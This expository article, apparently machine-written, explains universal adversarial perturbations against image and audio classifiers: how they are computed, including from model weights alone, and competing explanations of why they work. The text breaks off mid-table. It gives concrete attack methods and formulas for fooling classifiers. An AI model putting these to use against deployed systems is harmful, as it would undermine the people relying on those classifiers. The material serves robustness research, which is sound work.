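# Universal adversarial perturbations: do they come from a model's weights or from its training data?

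## What it would mean for a perturbation to come from the weights

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one small, fixed change that makes a trained neural network answer wrongly when added to almost any input. Researchers have studied UAPs most in image classifiers, which sort photographs into classes such as "whale" or "turtle". There, the perturbation is a faint pattern that is hard to see. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for six leading image classifiers of the time. Other groups soon found counterparts for video, audio and text, which Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) review in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*.

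Since 2017 several groups have also computed UAPs from the trained model alone, without any real images. Whether this shows that UAPs come from the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) and have little to do with the training data depends on what "come from" means. A very small network can show why the question is difficult.

### A network small enough to work by hand

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns one class from a fixed list. Consider a toy classifier for images of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with two classes, cat and dog. It computes two scores and returns the class with the higher one:

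cat = 3x₁ − x₂
dog = −x₁ + 3x₂

The numbers 3, −1, −1 and 3 are the toy classifier's weights, and the two scores are its logits. Most classifiers then convert their logits into probabilities, but this doesn't change their order, so the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The image (5, 6) has logits 9 and 13, so the toy classifier returns dog.

Real networks stack many such steps, called layers. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, write a layer as z = g(Wu + b). The layer multiplies its input u by a matrix of weights W, adds constants b, and applies a simple function g to each result. A common choice of g, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs z, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. If the toy classifier ended in a ReLU, the image (1, 9), with scores −6 and 26, would produce the activations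 0 and 26.

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of how much each output changes per small change in each input pixel. For the toy classifier, it is the weight matrix. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the cat score by 0.3 and lowers the dog score by 0.1, whatever the image. In a network with ReLUs, the Jacobian varies from image to image because the image determines which units output zero. This is one reason an attacker who has the weights may still want images.

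Some changes to the input have more effect than others of the same length. Adding (1, 1) to the pixels changes the toy scores by (2, 2), which is twice as long. Adding (1, −1) changes them by (4, −4), which is four times as long, and the matrix stretches no other direction more. That direction is the matrix's top singular vector, and the stretch factor, 4, is the top singular value. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) bases an attack on this idea. For a small perturbation, the change in a layer's output is roughly the Jacobian times the perturbation, so the directions that the Jacobian stretches most are good candidates for the attack.

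Adding (1, −1) to the image (5, 6) gives (6, 5), with logits 13 and 9, so the toy classifier's answer changes from dog to cat. The same vector also turns (2, 3) from dog to cat. It doesn't change the answer on (1, 9), which lies too far on the dog side, or on (7, 2), which was already classified as cat. The vector works on two of the four images, and anyone could have found it by inspecting the weights, without looking at an image.

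### One vector, a budget and a fooling rate

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation as a vector v that meets two conditions. Writing k(x) for the class that the network returns for image x, they are:

- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, so that the size of v stays within a budget ξ;
- k(x + v) ≠ k(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, for an image x drawn at random from the natural images in question.

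They measured a perturbation's size either by the largest change to any single pixel value, with a limit of 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or by the ordinary length of the vector, with a limit of 2,000. The average image in their test set measured about 250 by the first method and 50,000 by the second, so either limit allows a perturbation about 4% as large as the average image. Zhang and colleagues report that the limit of 10 per pixel remains popular.

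The fooling rate is the share of test images whose predicted class changes when v is added. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) instead defines it as the share of perturbed images that the network misclassifies. If a network misclassifies 30% of clean images, a perturbation of zero has a fooling rate of 30% under that definition and 0% under the first.

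An untargeted UAP only has to change the prediction, while a targeted UAP has to push inputs towards one class that the attacker chooses. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) writes the targeted condition as N(x + δ) = yₜ, where N is the network, x the input, δ the perturbation and yₜ the chosen class.

The older kind of adversarial perturbation works on one image only. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, gave a fast way to find a nearly minimal one. For a linear classifier, the method finds the exact minimum by moving the image straight to the nearest boundary between classes. In the toy example, (5, 6) reaches a tie between cat and dog after a change of (0.5, −0.5). For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats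 until the class changes. The resulting perturbations averaged 0.27% of the image's length for the network CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. A UAP at 4% is therefore some 15 to 20 times as large as the perturbation a typical single image needs. However, the attacker computes a UAP only once and then simply adds it to each image, whereas a per-image attack needs the model and a new optimisation every time.

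### The 2016 algorithm

The original method builds the universal perturbation out of per-image ones.

1. Start with v = 0, a set of attack images, a budget and a desired fooling rate.
2. Take an image x and check whether x + v already gets a different class from x. If it does, go to the next image.
3. If it does not, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that carries x + v into another class, and add that change to v.
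4. Bring v back within the budget. With a limit of 10 per pixel, this means cutting every entry larger than 10 down to 10, and likewise at −10.
5. At the end of the set, measure the fooling rate on all its images. If it is too low, go through the set again.

Several passes are usually necessary because a correction for one image can undo the effect on another. The images need no labels, since the procedure compares the network's predictions only with each other. It does not look for the smallest UAP or find a unique one. Shuffling the images produced perturbations for the same network that looked related but were nearly perpendicular, with a normalised inner product of at most 0.1 between any two.

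They ran it on 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested the result on 50,000 validation images that they had not used to compute it.

| Network | Fooling rate, at most 10 per pixel | Fooling rate, length at most 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
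| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The rates on the attack images themselves were within 2.5 percentage points of these, so the perturbations were not merely fitted to those 10,000 images. Size alone does not explain the effect either, since random vectors of length 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's predictions. The researchers attributed the gap between random and universal perturbations to directions shared by the class boundaries around different images.

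Even 500 images, less than one per class, were enough to produce a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. The number of images needed also depended partly on the algorithm. Khrulkov and Oseledets later achieved fooling rates above 40% on three networks with 64 images, and estimated that the 2016 method needed roughly 3,000 for similar rates.

Retraining gave limited protection. After five more passes over a training set in which about half the images had a UAP added, a newly computed perturbation still fooled VGG-F 76.2% of the time. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%.

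The loop is still in use. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) applies it to networks that recognise radio transmitters by their signals, with DeepFool or another method for the inner step.

### Three questions in one

Someone who says that UAPs come from the weights may be answering any of three questions. Does an attacker need images to compute the perturbation? Did the network learn its sensitivity to the perturbation from patterns in the training data? Does that sensitivity follow from the architecture, that is, from how the layers are wired before training?

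The evidence is now fairly clear that an attacker doesn't need images. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, reached an average fooling rate of 89.95% on five ImageNet networks without using real images to compute the perturbation. The 2016 algorithm, which used 10,000 training images, averages 82.5% on the same architectures if CaffeNet is substituted for the closely related AlexNet.

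But this explains very little about what made the networks sensitive, because weights are a product of training data. Ioffe and Szegedy describe training as a search for the parameters Θ that minimise (1/N) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, Θ), the average loss ℓ over the N training examples xᵢ, so changing the examples changes which parameters minimise the loss.

Suppose the toy classifier got its weights from pictures in which cats were bright on the left and dogs bright on the right. If the same design were trained on pictures in which cats were bright all over and dogs dark all over, the scores might be cat = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and dog = −2x₁ − 2x₂. The top singular vector would then be along (1, 1) instead of (1, −1). An attacker can compute this vector from the weight matrix without seeing a picture, but its direction depends on the training pictures. A data-free attack therefore shows that the trained model contains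 enough information to build a UAP, but not how the information got there.

Architecture can matter in the same example. If the architecture forced both pixels to share a single weight within each score, (1, −1) could never change any score, whatever the training images looked like. Convolutional networks, which nearly all the early experiments used, share weights in a related way by applying the same small filter at every position in the image. So the architecture may limit which directions can change the scores while the training data determines which of them do, and explaining a perturbation by one does not rule out the other.

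Telling whether the cause lies in the training data or the network's design takes a different kind of experiment from an attack. One has to vary one factor while holding the other fixed, or examine an untrained network. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared six networks of different designs, but all were convolutional and trained on ImageNet. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on more than 53% of images, which suggests a shared cause. Because the networks had both convolution and training data in common, the transfer is equally compatible with a cause in either.

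The literature often conflates these questions. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), for instance, describes data-independent methods as focusing on the "intrinsic characteristics" of models. That phrase fairly describes what the attacker works with, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the model's sensitivity doesn't depend on its training data.

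### What the attacker has to work with

"Data-free" is also used loosely. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) use "data-independent" only for techniques that use no images, whereas Zhang and colleagues' data-free methods include one that uses real photographs from COCO, a public dataset other than ImageNet. Stating exactly what went into the computation is more informative, and these inputs fall into roughly five levels.

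At the most restricted level the attacker has the weights only, and works on the matrices directly without running the network on any input.

An attacker can run the network on the perturbation alone, or on the perturbation added to random noise, and adjust the perturbation until the activations become abnormally large. Some versions use a range prior, which is noise with the average colour and value range of natural images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats this as a small piece of prior knowledge about the training data. *LymphNode* (2026), a scheme for locking a model against unauthorised use, adopts a data-free method because stronger recent methods typically need extensive training data.

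The attacker can also use the network to generate substitutes for real images. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) calls these substitutes "class impressions". To make one, the attacker starts from noise and changes the pixels until the network assigns the image to a chosen class with high confidence. The attacker then computes the perturbation on the resulting images.

Proxy images are real pictures from a dataset the model was not trained on. They carry the general statistics of photographs, such as edges and textures, but no information about the particular training set.

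Finally, the attacker may have the training data. This was the setup in 2016, and it is still a standard test case. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026), the attacker has both the weights and the training dataset of a surgical robot's control policy, and optimises one fixed perturbation over all the camera images in that dataset.

These levels overlap somewhat, because a model file usually holds more than weights. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, each layer keeps a running average of these statistics. In the common setting that *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2026) describes, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the value for the current batch of training examples. The finished model keeps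 these averages as fixed constants, so anyone who downloads it also gets a summary of the activations that the training images produced at many depths of the network.

The stored averages contain a lot of information about the training data. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) synthesised images from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and trained a second network on those images alone. The second network reached 30% accuracy on real pictures when the synthesis ignored the stored averages, and 91% when the synthetic images had to match them. The original model reached 95%. An attack that uses these statistics needs no images, but it draws on measurements of the training data. The original VGG networks, designed in 2014, a year before batch normalisation, store no such averages, so data-free attacks that succeed on them must rely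 on something else in the model.

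## Why one perturbation works on many images

In the two-pixel toy classifier, one vector changes the answer on many images because the boundary between cat and dog is the straight line x₁ = x₂. The shortest way across it is in the direction (1, −1) from every dog image and (−1, 1) from every cat image. An ImageNet classifier can have a boundary between any two of its 1,000 classes, and these boundaries may bend, so it is not obvious why a step that moves a photograph of a whale across its nearest boundary should also move a photograph of a turtle across its nearest boundary.

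There are two main explanations. The geometric one is that the decision boundaries near different images face, or bend, in the same directions. The other is that the network responds to the perturbation as a signal and to the photograph as background noise. Proponents usually present these as alternatives, though some of the evidence supports both.

### The shortest way out of each class

Random noise can also fool a network if it is large enough. The length it needs is proportional to √d · ‖r‖, where d is the number of pixel values in the image and ‖r‖ is the distance from the image to its nearest boundary. For ImageNet this is about 20,000, ten times the length of the UAPs that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed in 2016. They reasoned that if the boundaries near different images were oriented in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as long as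 the noise.

To look for the regularity, they computed the smallest perturbation r(x) that changes the class of each image x. This vector meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces near that image. They scaled every r(x) to length 1, made the vectors the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values.

These singular values show how many independent directions are needed to describe the columns. With n images in the toy example, every column is (0.71, −0.71) or its opposite, so the first singular value is √n and the second is zero. If the columns pointed in random directions in the plane, both values would be about √(n/2). For the network CaffeNet, the singular values decreased quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors decreased slowly. Most of CaffeNet's directions therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions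 than the full image space, which has about 150,000.

A quick fall-off shows that the directions are redundant. To test whether they also fool a network, the researchers drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images they had not used to construct the subspace. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of them, against 10% for a random vector from the whole image space. A small subspace takes few samples to estimate, which helps explain why a few hundred images are enough to compute a useful UAP.

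But 38% is still far below the roughly 85% that the 2016 algorithm reached with a perturbation of the same length. The researchers attributed the gap to the algorithm searching for the best direction in the subspace instead of taking one at random. A year later, they found that the subspace was also incomplete.

### Flat boundaries and curved ones

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves two theorems about when universal perturbations must exist. Both assume that every image is the same distance from its nearest boundary, and set that distance to 1.

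The theorem for flat boundaries assumes that the boundary near each image behaves like a plane, and that the directions r(x) lie in a subspace of m dimensions, up to a small error ξ. Under these assumptions, there is a vector v of length at most √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)), where e ≈ 2.718. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images, either adding or subtracting v changes the class.

The proof draws v at random from the subspace. If v has length ρ, its component along any fixed direction in the subspace is typically about ρ/√m. That component has to reach 1 to cross the boundary, so a length on the order of √m is enough for most images. If random vectors work on most images on average, at least one vector must work on at least that average share of images.

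For a linear classifier with L classes, the directions span L − 1 dimensions. Up to constant factors, a universal vector for 1,000 classes therefore needs a length of about √999 ≈ 32, while random noise needs about √150,000 ≈ 390.

However, the flat model covers a vector that can be added to some images and subtracted from others, whereas a UAP must be added to every image. In the toy classifier, adding (1, −1) can only turn dogs into cats, so with equal numbers of both it fools at most half of the images. The boundary directions of deep networks also take more dimensions to describe than there are classes, which makes the bound too loose to explain UAPs as small as the real ones.

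If the decision boundary curves around an image, a perturbation can change the image's class even when it moves the image at a right angle to the shortest path to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, an image moved this way never crosses it. Now suppose the image is 1 unit from a curved boundary, and its class region fits inside a circle of radius 50 that touches the boundary at the nearest point. The image leaves the circle after moving √(50² − 49²) ≈ 10 units, so it has left its class region by then. Moving the opposite way works equally well, so the perturbation's sign doesn't matter.

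The theorem for curved boundaries has these assumptions:

- Near almost every image, a quadratic approximation of the boundary is reliable, in the sense that any step across the approximation (up to the length in the theorem) really does change the class.
- There is a subspace of m dimensions in which a randomly chosen direction has, with probability at least 1 − β, a boundary that bends around the image with curvature of at least κ. This holds for almost every image.

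Then there is a vector of length at most κ⁻¹√(2 log(2/δ)/m) + κ^(−1/2) that, when added to the images, changes the class of at least a share 1 − δ − β of them. This bound shrinks as the boundaries curve more sharply. The theorem makes no assumption about which way the boundaries face. Its proof also suggests a way to construct universal perturbations, because random vectors from the subspace along which the boundaries curve should work.

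The researchers tried the method on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 attack images, they computed the Hessian at the nearest boundary point. This matrix of second derivatives describes how the boundary bends. They averaged the matrices and kept the directions of greatest average curvature. Random vectors from the resulting subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but required at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the older kind of subspace, built only from the directions r(x), did worse on the same network.

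This also explains some of the earlier observations. Random vectors from one subspace are nearly perpendicular to each other, which fits the finding that shuffling the attack images produces varied UAPs. Retraining a network against some of these UAPs leaves it vulnerable along other directions in the subspace. The subspaces of different networks also overlap, which may be why UAPs transfer between them. Along one fixed direction that the researchers derived from CaffeNet, the boundaries of VGG-16 also bent around most of the images they plotted.

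The experiment supports the mechanism, but it is weaker evidence that the theorem's conditions hold. The researchers checked that the *average* curvature was positive on validation images, whereas the theorem requires a minimum curvature near almost every image. The 85% figure also comes from a small network with ten classes. For ImageNet, they plotted cross-sections of CaffeNet's boundary, which bent strongly along a UAP and hardly at all along random directions.

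### The directions a network classifies with

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that a network's boundaries bend in the same few directions near so many images because the network uses those directions to tell the classes apart.

They repeated the curvature analysis separately for each class. To study "frog", for example, they moved images of other classes to the boundary with "frog" and averaged the Hessians there. Directions of strong positive curvature pushed images into the class, directions of strong negative curvature pushed them out of it, and flat directions had almost no effect. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding mild diamond striping to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, and the same striping worked almost regardless of the starting image.

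The score for "frog" rose steadily as the researchers added more of the striping, and rose in much the same way when they subtracted it. Along these directions, the curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The score of an image is therefore roughly G(s) + H(rest), where s is the amount of the pattern in the image and "rest" is everything else. Because the pattern's contribution hardly depends on the rest of the image, one perturbation can work on many images.

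Jetley and colleagues tested whether ordinary classification relies on the same directions by projecting each image onto the few most curved directions per class and giving the result to the network. In many cases, a relatively small number of these directions was enough to determine the classification of both training and test images, while the same number of flat directions was of little use. Adversarial perturbations, including UAPs from the 2016 algorithm, had most of their length in the directions useful for classification. When the researchers confined DeepFool to a subspace, it found small perturbations only if the subspace also captured what was recognisable in the images.

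If that is right, a defence that discards the vulnerable directions should also lose accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before giving them to AlexNet. Accuracy dropped from 57.75% to 48.10%. Perturbations computed for the unmodified network fooled it on 41.65% of images instead of all of them. Making the same perturbations ten times larger, still only about 1.5% of an image's norm, raised the rate to 88.30% and removed most of the apparent gain in robustness.

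Jetley and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity "is clearly learned purposefully from the training data". The projection test is good evidence for this, since directions unrelated to the data would hardly help to classify new images. However, the study tested only trained convolutional networks, so its results can't show how much the architecture limited the choice of directions. They also don't prove that an accurate classifier has to be vulnerable. Jetley and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the simple way these networks respond to a pattern, with a score that keeps rising regardless of how the pattern got into the image. A pattern that predicts the label but can be reversed by a small change is now called a non-robust feature.

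### The perturbation as the signal

Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), set the boundaries aside and compared the network's outputs directly. They fed VGG-19 an image a, a perturbation b, and the sum c = a + b, and recorded all 1,000 logits for each. Then they computed the Pearson correlation between the logits of the sum and those of each part:

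r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

Here cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation, both taken over the 1,000 classes. A value of 1 means the two lists of logits rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The part that correlates more strongly with the sum contributes more to the output.

They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, adding the two photographs in each pair together. In 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same class as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these cases it was the photograph whose logits correlated more strongly with those of the sum. In the other 555 pairs, the sum received a third class, and the two correlations were closer together. As expected, random noise had less influence than the image it was added to. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the logits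 of the noisy image still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean one.

A UAP with the target class "sea lion" reversed this relationship. The logits of the sum followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph, even though a person looking at the sum would see only the photograph. Zhang and colleagues wrote that "UAPs are features while images behave like noise to them", and they then computed targeted UAPs with unrelated photographs as the background.

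The effect was weaker for an untargeted UAP and disappeared for perturbations built for a single image. The logits of such a perturbation alone were only weakly related to those of the perturbed photograph, and the photograph still contributed much to the combined logits. A single-image perturbation seems to form a pattern only together with its own image, which would explain why it rarely works on another. The main comparisons use one randomly chosen photograph, and a supplement covers more images and networks.

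Zhang and colleagues contrast their view with that of Jetley and colleagues because theirs doesn't depend on the curvature of the decision boundary, but the two views are easier to reconcile than this suggests. If a score is roughly G(s) + H(rest), the perturbation contributes G whatever the image is, which is much of what it means for the perturbation to be a feature.

Addition alone doesn't explain why the perturbation dominates. Suppose the logits of the image and the perturbation are unrelated and add up, and the perturbation's logits vary k times as much across the classes. The correlation between the image's logits and the sum is then 1/√(1 + k²), which falls to 0.1 only when k is about 10. Either the perturbation's logits do vary that much more, or the network loses part of the image while processing it. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, describing the image's features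 as corrupted until the network can't recognise them.

### Patterns that fix the output

If some perturbations dominate the output by accident, one can also search for perturbations that do so as completely as possible. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, start from the usual definition of a robust network, for which f(x + δ) = f(x) for every small perturbation δ. They swap the roles of the two inputs and look for a small δ such that

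f(x + δ) = f(δ) for every natural image x.

Such a perturbation would make the output independent of the image. To approximate one, they minimise a loss equal to one minus the cosine similarity between the logits f(δ) and f(x + δ), averaged over many images. The procedure starts from δ = 0. For each batch of 32 images, it uses the gradient of the average loss to adjust δ, then brings δ back within the usual limit of 10 per pixel. They ran it for ten passes over 40,000 ImageNet validation images and kept another 10,000 for testing. Like the 2016 algorithm, the procedure needs no labels.

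Ye and colleagues then measured the dominance ratio, the share of perturbed test images that receive the same class as the perturbation alone. On VGG-19, which classified the perturbation alone as "common iguana" with 100% confidence, the ratio was 92.93%. When the loss used the ordinary distance between the two lists of logits instead of the angle, the ratio was 30.40%, and with a measure that compares them as probability distributions it was 9.24%. The angle probably gave a higher ratio because it ignores the overall size of the logits, which the image can change without changing their pattern.

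| Network | Class, using ImageNet images | Dominance ratio | Class, using COCO images | Dominance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | sock | 84.11% | church | 85.18% |
| VGG-19 | common iguana | 92.93% | common iguana | 87.89% |
| ResNet-152 | theater curtain | 84.40% | theater curtain | 84.31% |
| DenseNet-121 | carton | 77.51% | theater curtain | 74.30% |

The perturbations also worked well as ordinary UAPs, with a fooling rate of 97.45% on VGG-19 when computed from ImageNet images. Inside that network, the response to the perturbed image became more similar to the response to the perturbation through successive layers. Ye and colleagues describe the patterns as "data-independent" and as a unique property of each network, but the dominant class changed for two of the four networks when they used a different set of attack images, and for all four when they used artificial pictures of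 only four kinds of object. With the artificial pictures, VGG-19's class became "spider monkey", with a dominance ratio of 55.27%. A trained network evidently has several such patterns, and which one the search finds depends partly on the attack images.

Most older UAPs are also far less dominant. Ye and colleagues counted how many perturbed images VGG-19 assigned to the single most frequent class. The share was 15.67% for the 2016 algorithm, and 8.09% and 1.59% for two methods that train a second network to generate perturbations. All three fool VGG-19 on more than three quarters of images. A perturbation can therefore change most predictions without moving most images into one class, so the explanation that its signal drowns out the image fits some UAPs better than others.

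### Why most images end up in one class

Still, a share of 15.67% is over 150 times what an even spread over 1,000 classes would give, and the 2016 algorithm isn't designed to produce such a concentration. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already noticed the pattern. For GoogLeNet, they drew an arrow from each class to the class that most of its images moved to under a UAP. The arrows formed separate groups, and within each group most arrows pointed to one class. They supposed that these dominant classes occupy large regions of the image space, so an image pushed out of its own class is likely to land in one of them.

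Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested that idea on VGG-16 in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021). Their UAP had a fooling rate of 97.4% and sent 90.1% of all images to "brain coral". If the size of the regions were the whole explanation, "brain coral" would have to take up more space than the other 999 classes together, and random noise should also push images there. But noise strong enough to change 42.7% of the predictions sent only 50 of 50,000 images to "brain coral", which is the 0.1% expected by chance. The test rules out a strong version of the hypothesis, in which only size matters and a class's share of images is proportional to it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not claim this.

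A second objection is that the dominant class can change while the sizes of the regions stay the same. Computing the UAP from images of a single class barely lowered the fooling rate, but switching to images of another class produced a new dominant class.

Their own explanation is that the perturbation's logits outweigh those of the images. They averaged the logits of all perturbed images and found that the highest-scoring classes came in almost the same order as for the perturbation alone. The attack only pushes the logits of the perturbed image away from those of the clean image, but as the perturbation was computed, the perturbed images' logits also became more like the perturbation's, and the fooling rate rose.

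Optimising directly for the resemblance lowered the fooling rate from 97.4% to 94.6% on VGG-16 and from 90.2% to 80.2% on ResNet-152. Ye and colleagues reached 94.17% on ResNet-152 with essentially the same objective, so the drop may be due more to how each group ran the optimisation than to the objective.

The photograph still influences the prediction under these strong perturbations, rather than acting only as noise. Zhang and colleagues computed five UAPs for VGG-16, each of which left between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 predictions unchanged. For any two of the UAPs, the sets of images with unchanged predictions had more than 1,000 images in common, whereas independent sets of that size would share about 35. These resistant images tended to have strong edges and repetitive patterns, so some photographs carry a signal that the perturbation can't override.

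This explains how the perturbation imposes a class, but not why that class is "brain coral". Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), looked for the reason in a convolutional network that sorts short audio recordings into twelve classes, such as "left", "go", "silence" and "unknown". They computed ten UAPs with a version of the 2016 algorithm. In nine of the ten, "left" or "unknown" was dominant, and sometimes both were. When they prevented the algorithm from moving towards "left", "unknown" was dominant in nine out of ten runs. When they excluded both, other classes became dominant, mostly "up". The average fooling rate fell from 37.94% with no restriction to 34.90% with "left" excluded and 33.75% with both excluded, so the perturbations were most effective when the algorithm was unrestricted.

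The size of the regions didn't explain this either. The researchers classified a million samples of uniform noise, and all were classified as "silence", which was never dominant. This is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because uniform noise covers little of the space near real recordings.

In a more informative experiment, Vadillo and colleagues made perturbations without using any recordings. Starting from random noise, they adjusted a small perturbation until the network was as confident as possible that the perturbation *itself* belonged to a chosen class. They did this 100 times for each of the twelve classes, then added the results to real recordings. The perturbations worked as universal ones, and the network assigned most of the misclassified recordings to the chosen class. Some classes worked much better than others, with average fooling rates of 32.57% for "left" and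 30.31% for "unknown", compared with 16.91% for "yes". This suggests that a class becomes dominant because the network is especially sensitive to the patterns it associates with that class.

Vadillo and colleagues repeated the singular value test on audio and found that it can mislead. The singular values did not fall off quickly on the raw sound waves. They did on the compact frequency summary that the classifier computes from the sound, but this happened for random perturbations as well as adversarial ones, so the fall-off alone was not evidence about the boundaries.

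Random vectors from the leading adversarial directions fooled the network on about 48% of recordings, compared with 17% for the control. The researchers then added the first 50 singular vectors one at a time. For 84% of these vectors, the network classified more than half of the misclassified recordings as "left" or "unknown", compared with 32% of vectors in the control. The shared boundary directions therefore lead mainly into the dominant classes, whose patterns the network also picks up most readily.

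### What the accounts imply about the weights

After training, the weights and architecture determine every decision boundary. The boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs z where fᵢ(z) = fⱼ(z), and anyone with the model can compute both scores at any point. In that sense, the shared directions and their curvature are properties of the weights.

But the researchers took their measurements close to natural images, and the theorems assume shared directions only there. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and a model's weights don't show where that part is. Elsewhere the boundaries may look different. An attacker who probed the speech network at random inputs would start from "silence" every time and could learn only about that class's boundaries. So even if the geometric account is entirely correct, an attacker may not be able to find the shared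 directions without images.

The signal account is more encouraging for such an attacker, because computing f(δ) requires no image. Vadillo and colleagues tested this directly with perturbations computed without recordings. Those for "left" came within about five percentage points of the 37.94% that the UAP algorithm achieved with 1,200 recordings. However, the attacker would have to know that "left" was a better choice than "yes", and the researchers learned this by testing on recordings. Ye and colleagues, whose perturbations are the strongest of this type, also used photographs in the computation, as varied backgrounds against which the pattern had to remain effective.

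Some evidence suggests that a model's weights and natural images yield perturbations in similar directions. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) derives a perturbation for each class from the network's weights. For a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it reports that these perturbations aligned with those computed separately for individual test images. On ImageNet the alignment must be less consistent, because the fooling rate on VGG-16 was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37 others.

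## Computing a perturbation directly from the weights

For a linear classifier, the weights alone nearly determine the best perturbation. Each class i has a row of weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, and its score for an image x is wᵢ·x + bᵢ. If the classifier puts the image in class l, adding a perturbation Δ reduces the lead of class l over class i by (wᵢ − wₗ)·Δ, whatever the image. With a budget of ε per pixel, the attacker gains most by moving every pixel by the full budget, up where wᵢ has the larger entry and down where wₗ does:

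Δ = ε · sign(wᵢ − wₗ)

Here sign turns each positive entry into 1 and each negative entry into −1. The lead falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in wᵢ − wₗ.

In the cat and dog classifier, the difference between the rows is (4, −4), so the perturbation against dogs is ε(1, −1), which reduces the dog score's lead over the cat score by 8ε. For the image (5, 6), the lead is 4, so the scores tie at ε = 0.5, which is also what DeepFool finds. With more than two classes, the attacker has to choose which class i to push towards. The best choice is the class with the nearest boundary, and the image matters only for this choice.

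### Multiplying the layers into one matrix

In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta and colleagues extend this formula to deep networks with two approximations. The attacker can't know which class is nearest without an image, so the perturbation pushes towards the average of all the other classes. Because a deep network isn't linear, they replace it with a linear one by keeping the weights, removing the activation functions, and replacing max-pooling, which passes on the largest value in each small patch, with average-pooling.

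What remains is a chain of matrix multiplications, which collapses into a single matrix U = Wₙ···W₂W₁ with one row uⱼ for each class. For K classes, the perturbation against class j is

Δⱼ = ε · sign( (1/(K−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢ − uⱼ )

The matrices of a convolutional network are so large that multiplying them out takes a lot of computation, so Gupta and colleagues instead compute U by differentiating the linear network's scores at one random input. A linear network has the same derivative everywhere, so a random input works as well as a photograph. The calculation takes seconds and requires no search or tuning.

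A network with three pixels, two hidden units and two classes is small enough to work by hand. Let its matrices be

W₁ = [[1, 0, −1], [0, 2, 1]]
W₂ = [[1, 1], [2, −1]]

Their product is U = W₂W₁ = [[1, 2, 0], [2, −2, −3]]. Class 2 is the only other class, so the perturbation against class 1 depends on u₂ − u₁ = (1, −4, −3). With a budget of 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, −0.1). In the linear network, it reduces class 1's lead by 0.1 × (1 + 4 + 3) = 0.8 for every input.

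Now put a ReLU back between the two matrices and add the perturbation to two inputs:

| Input | Hidden units before the ReLU, clean | Hidden units before the ReLU, perturbed | Lead of class 1, clean | Lead of class 1, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.3) | (−0.2, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.4 |

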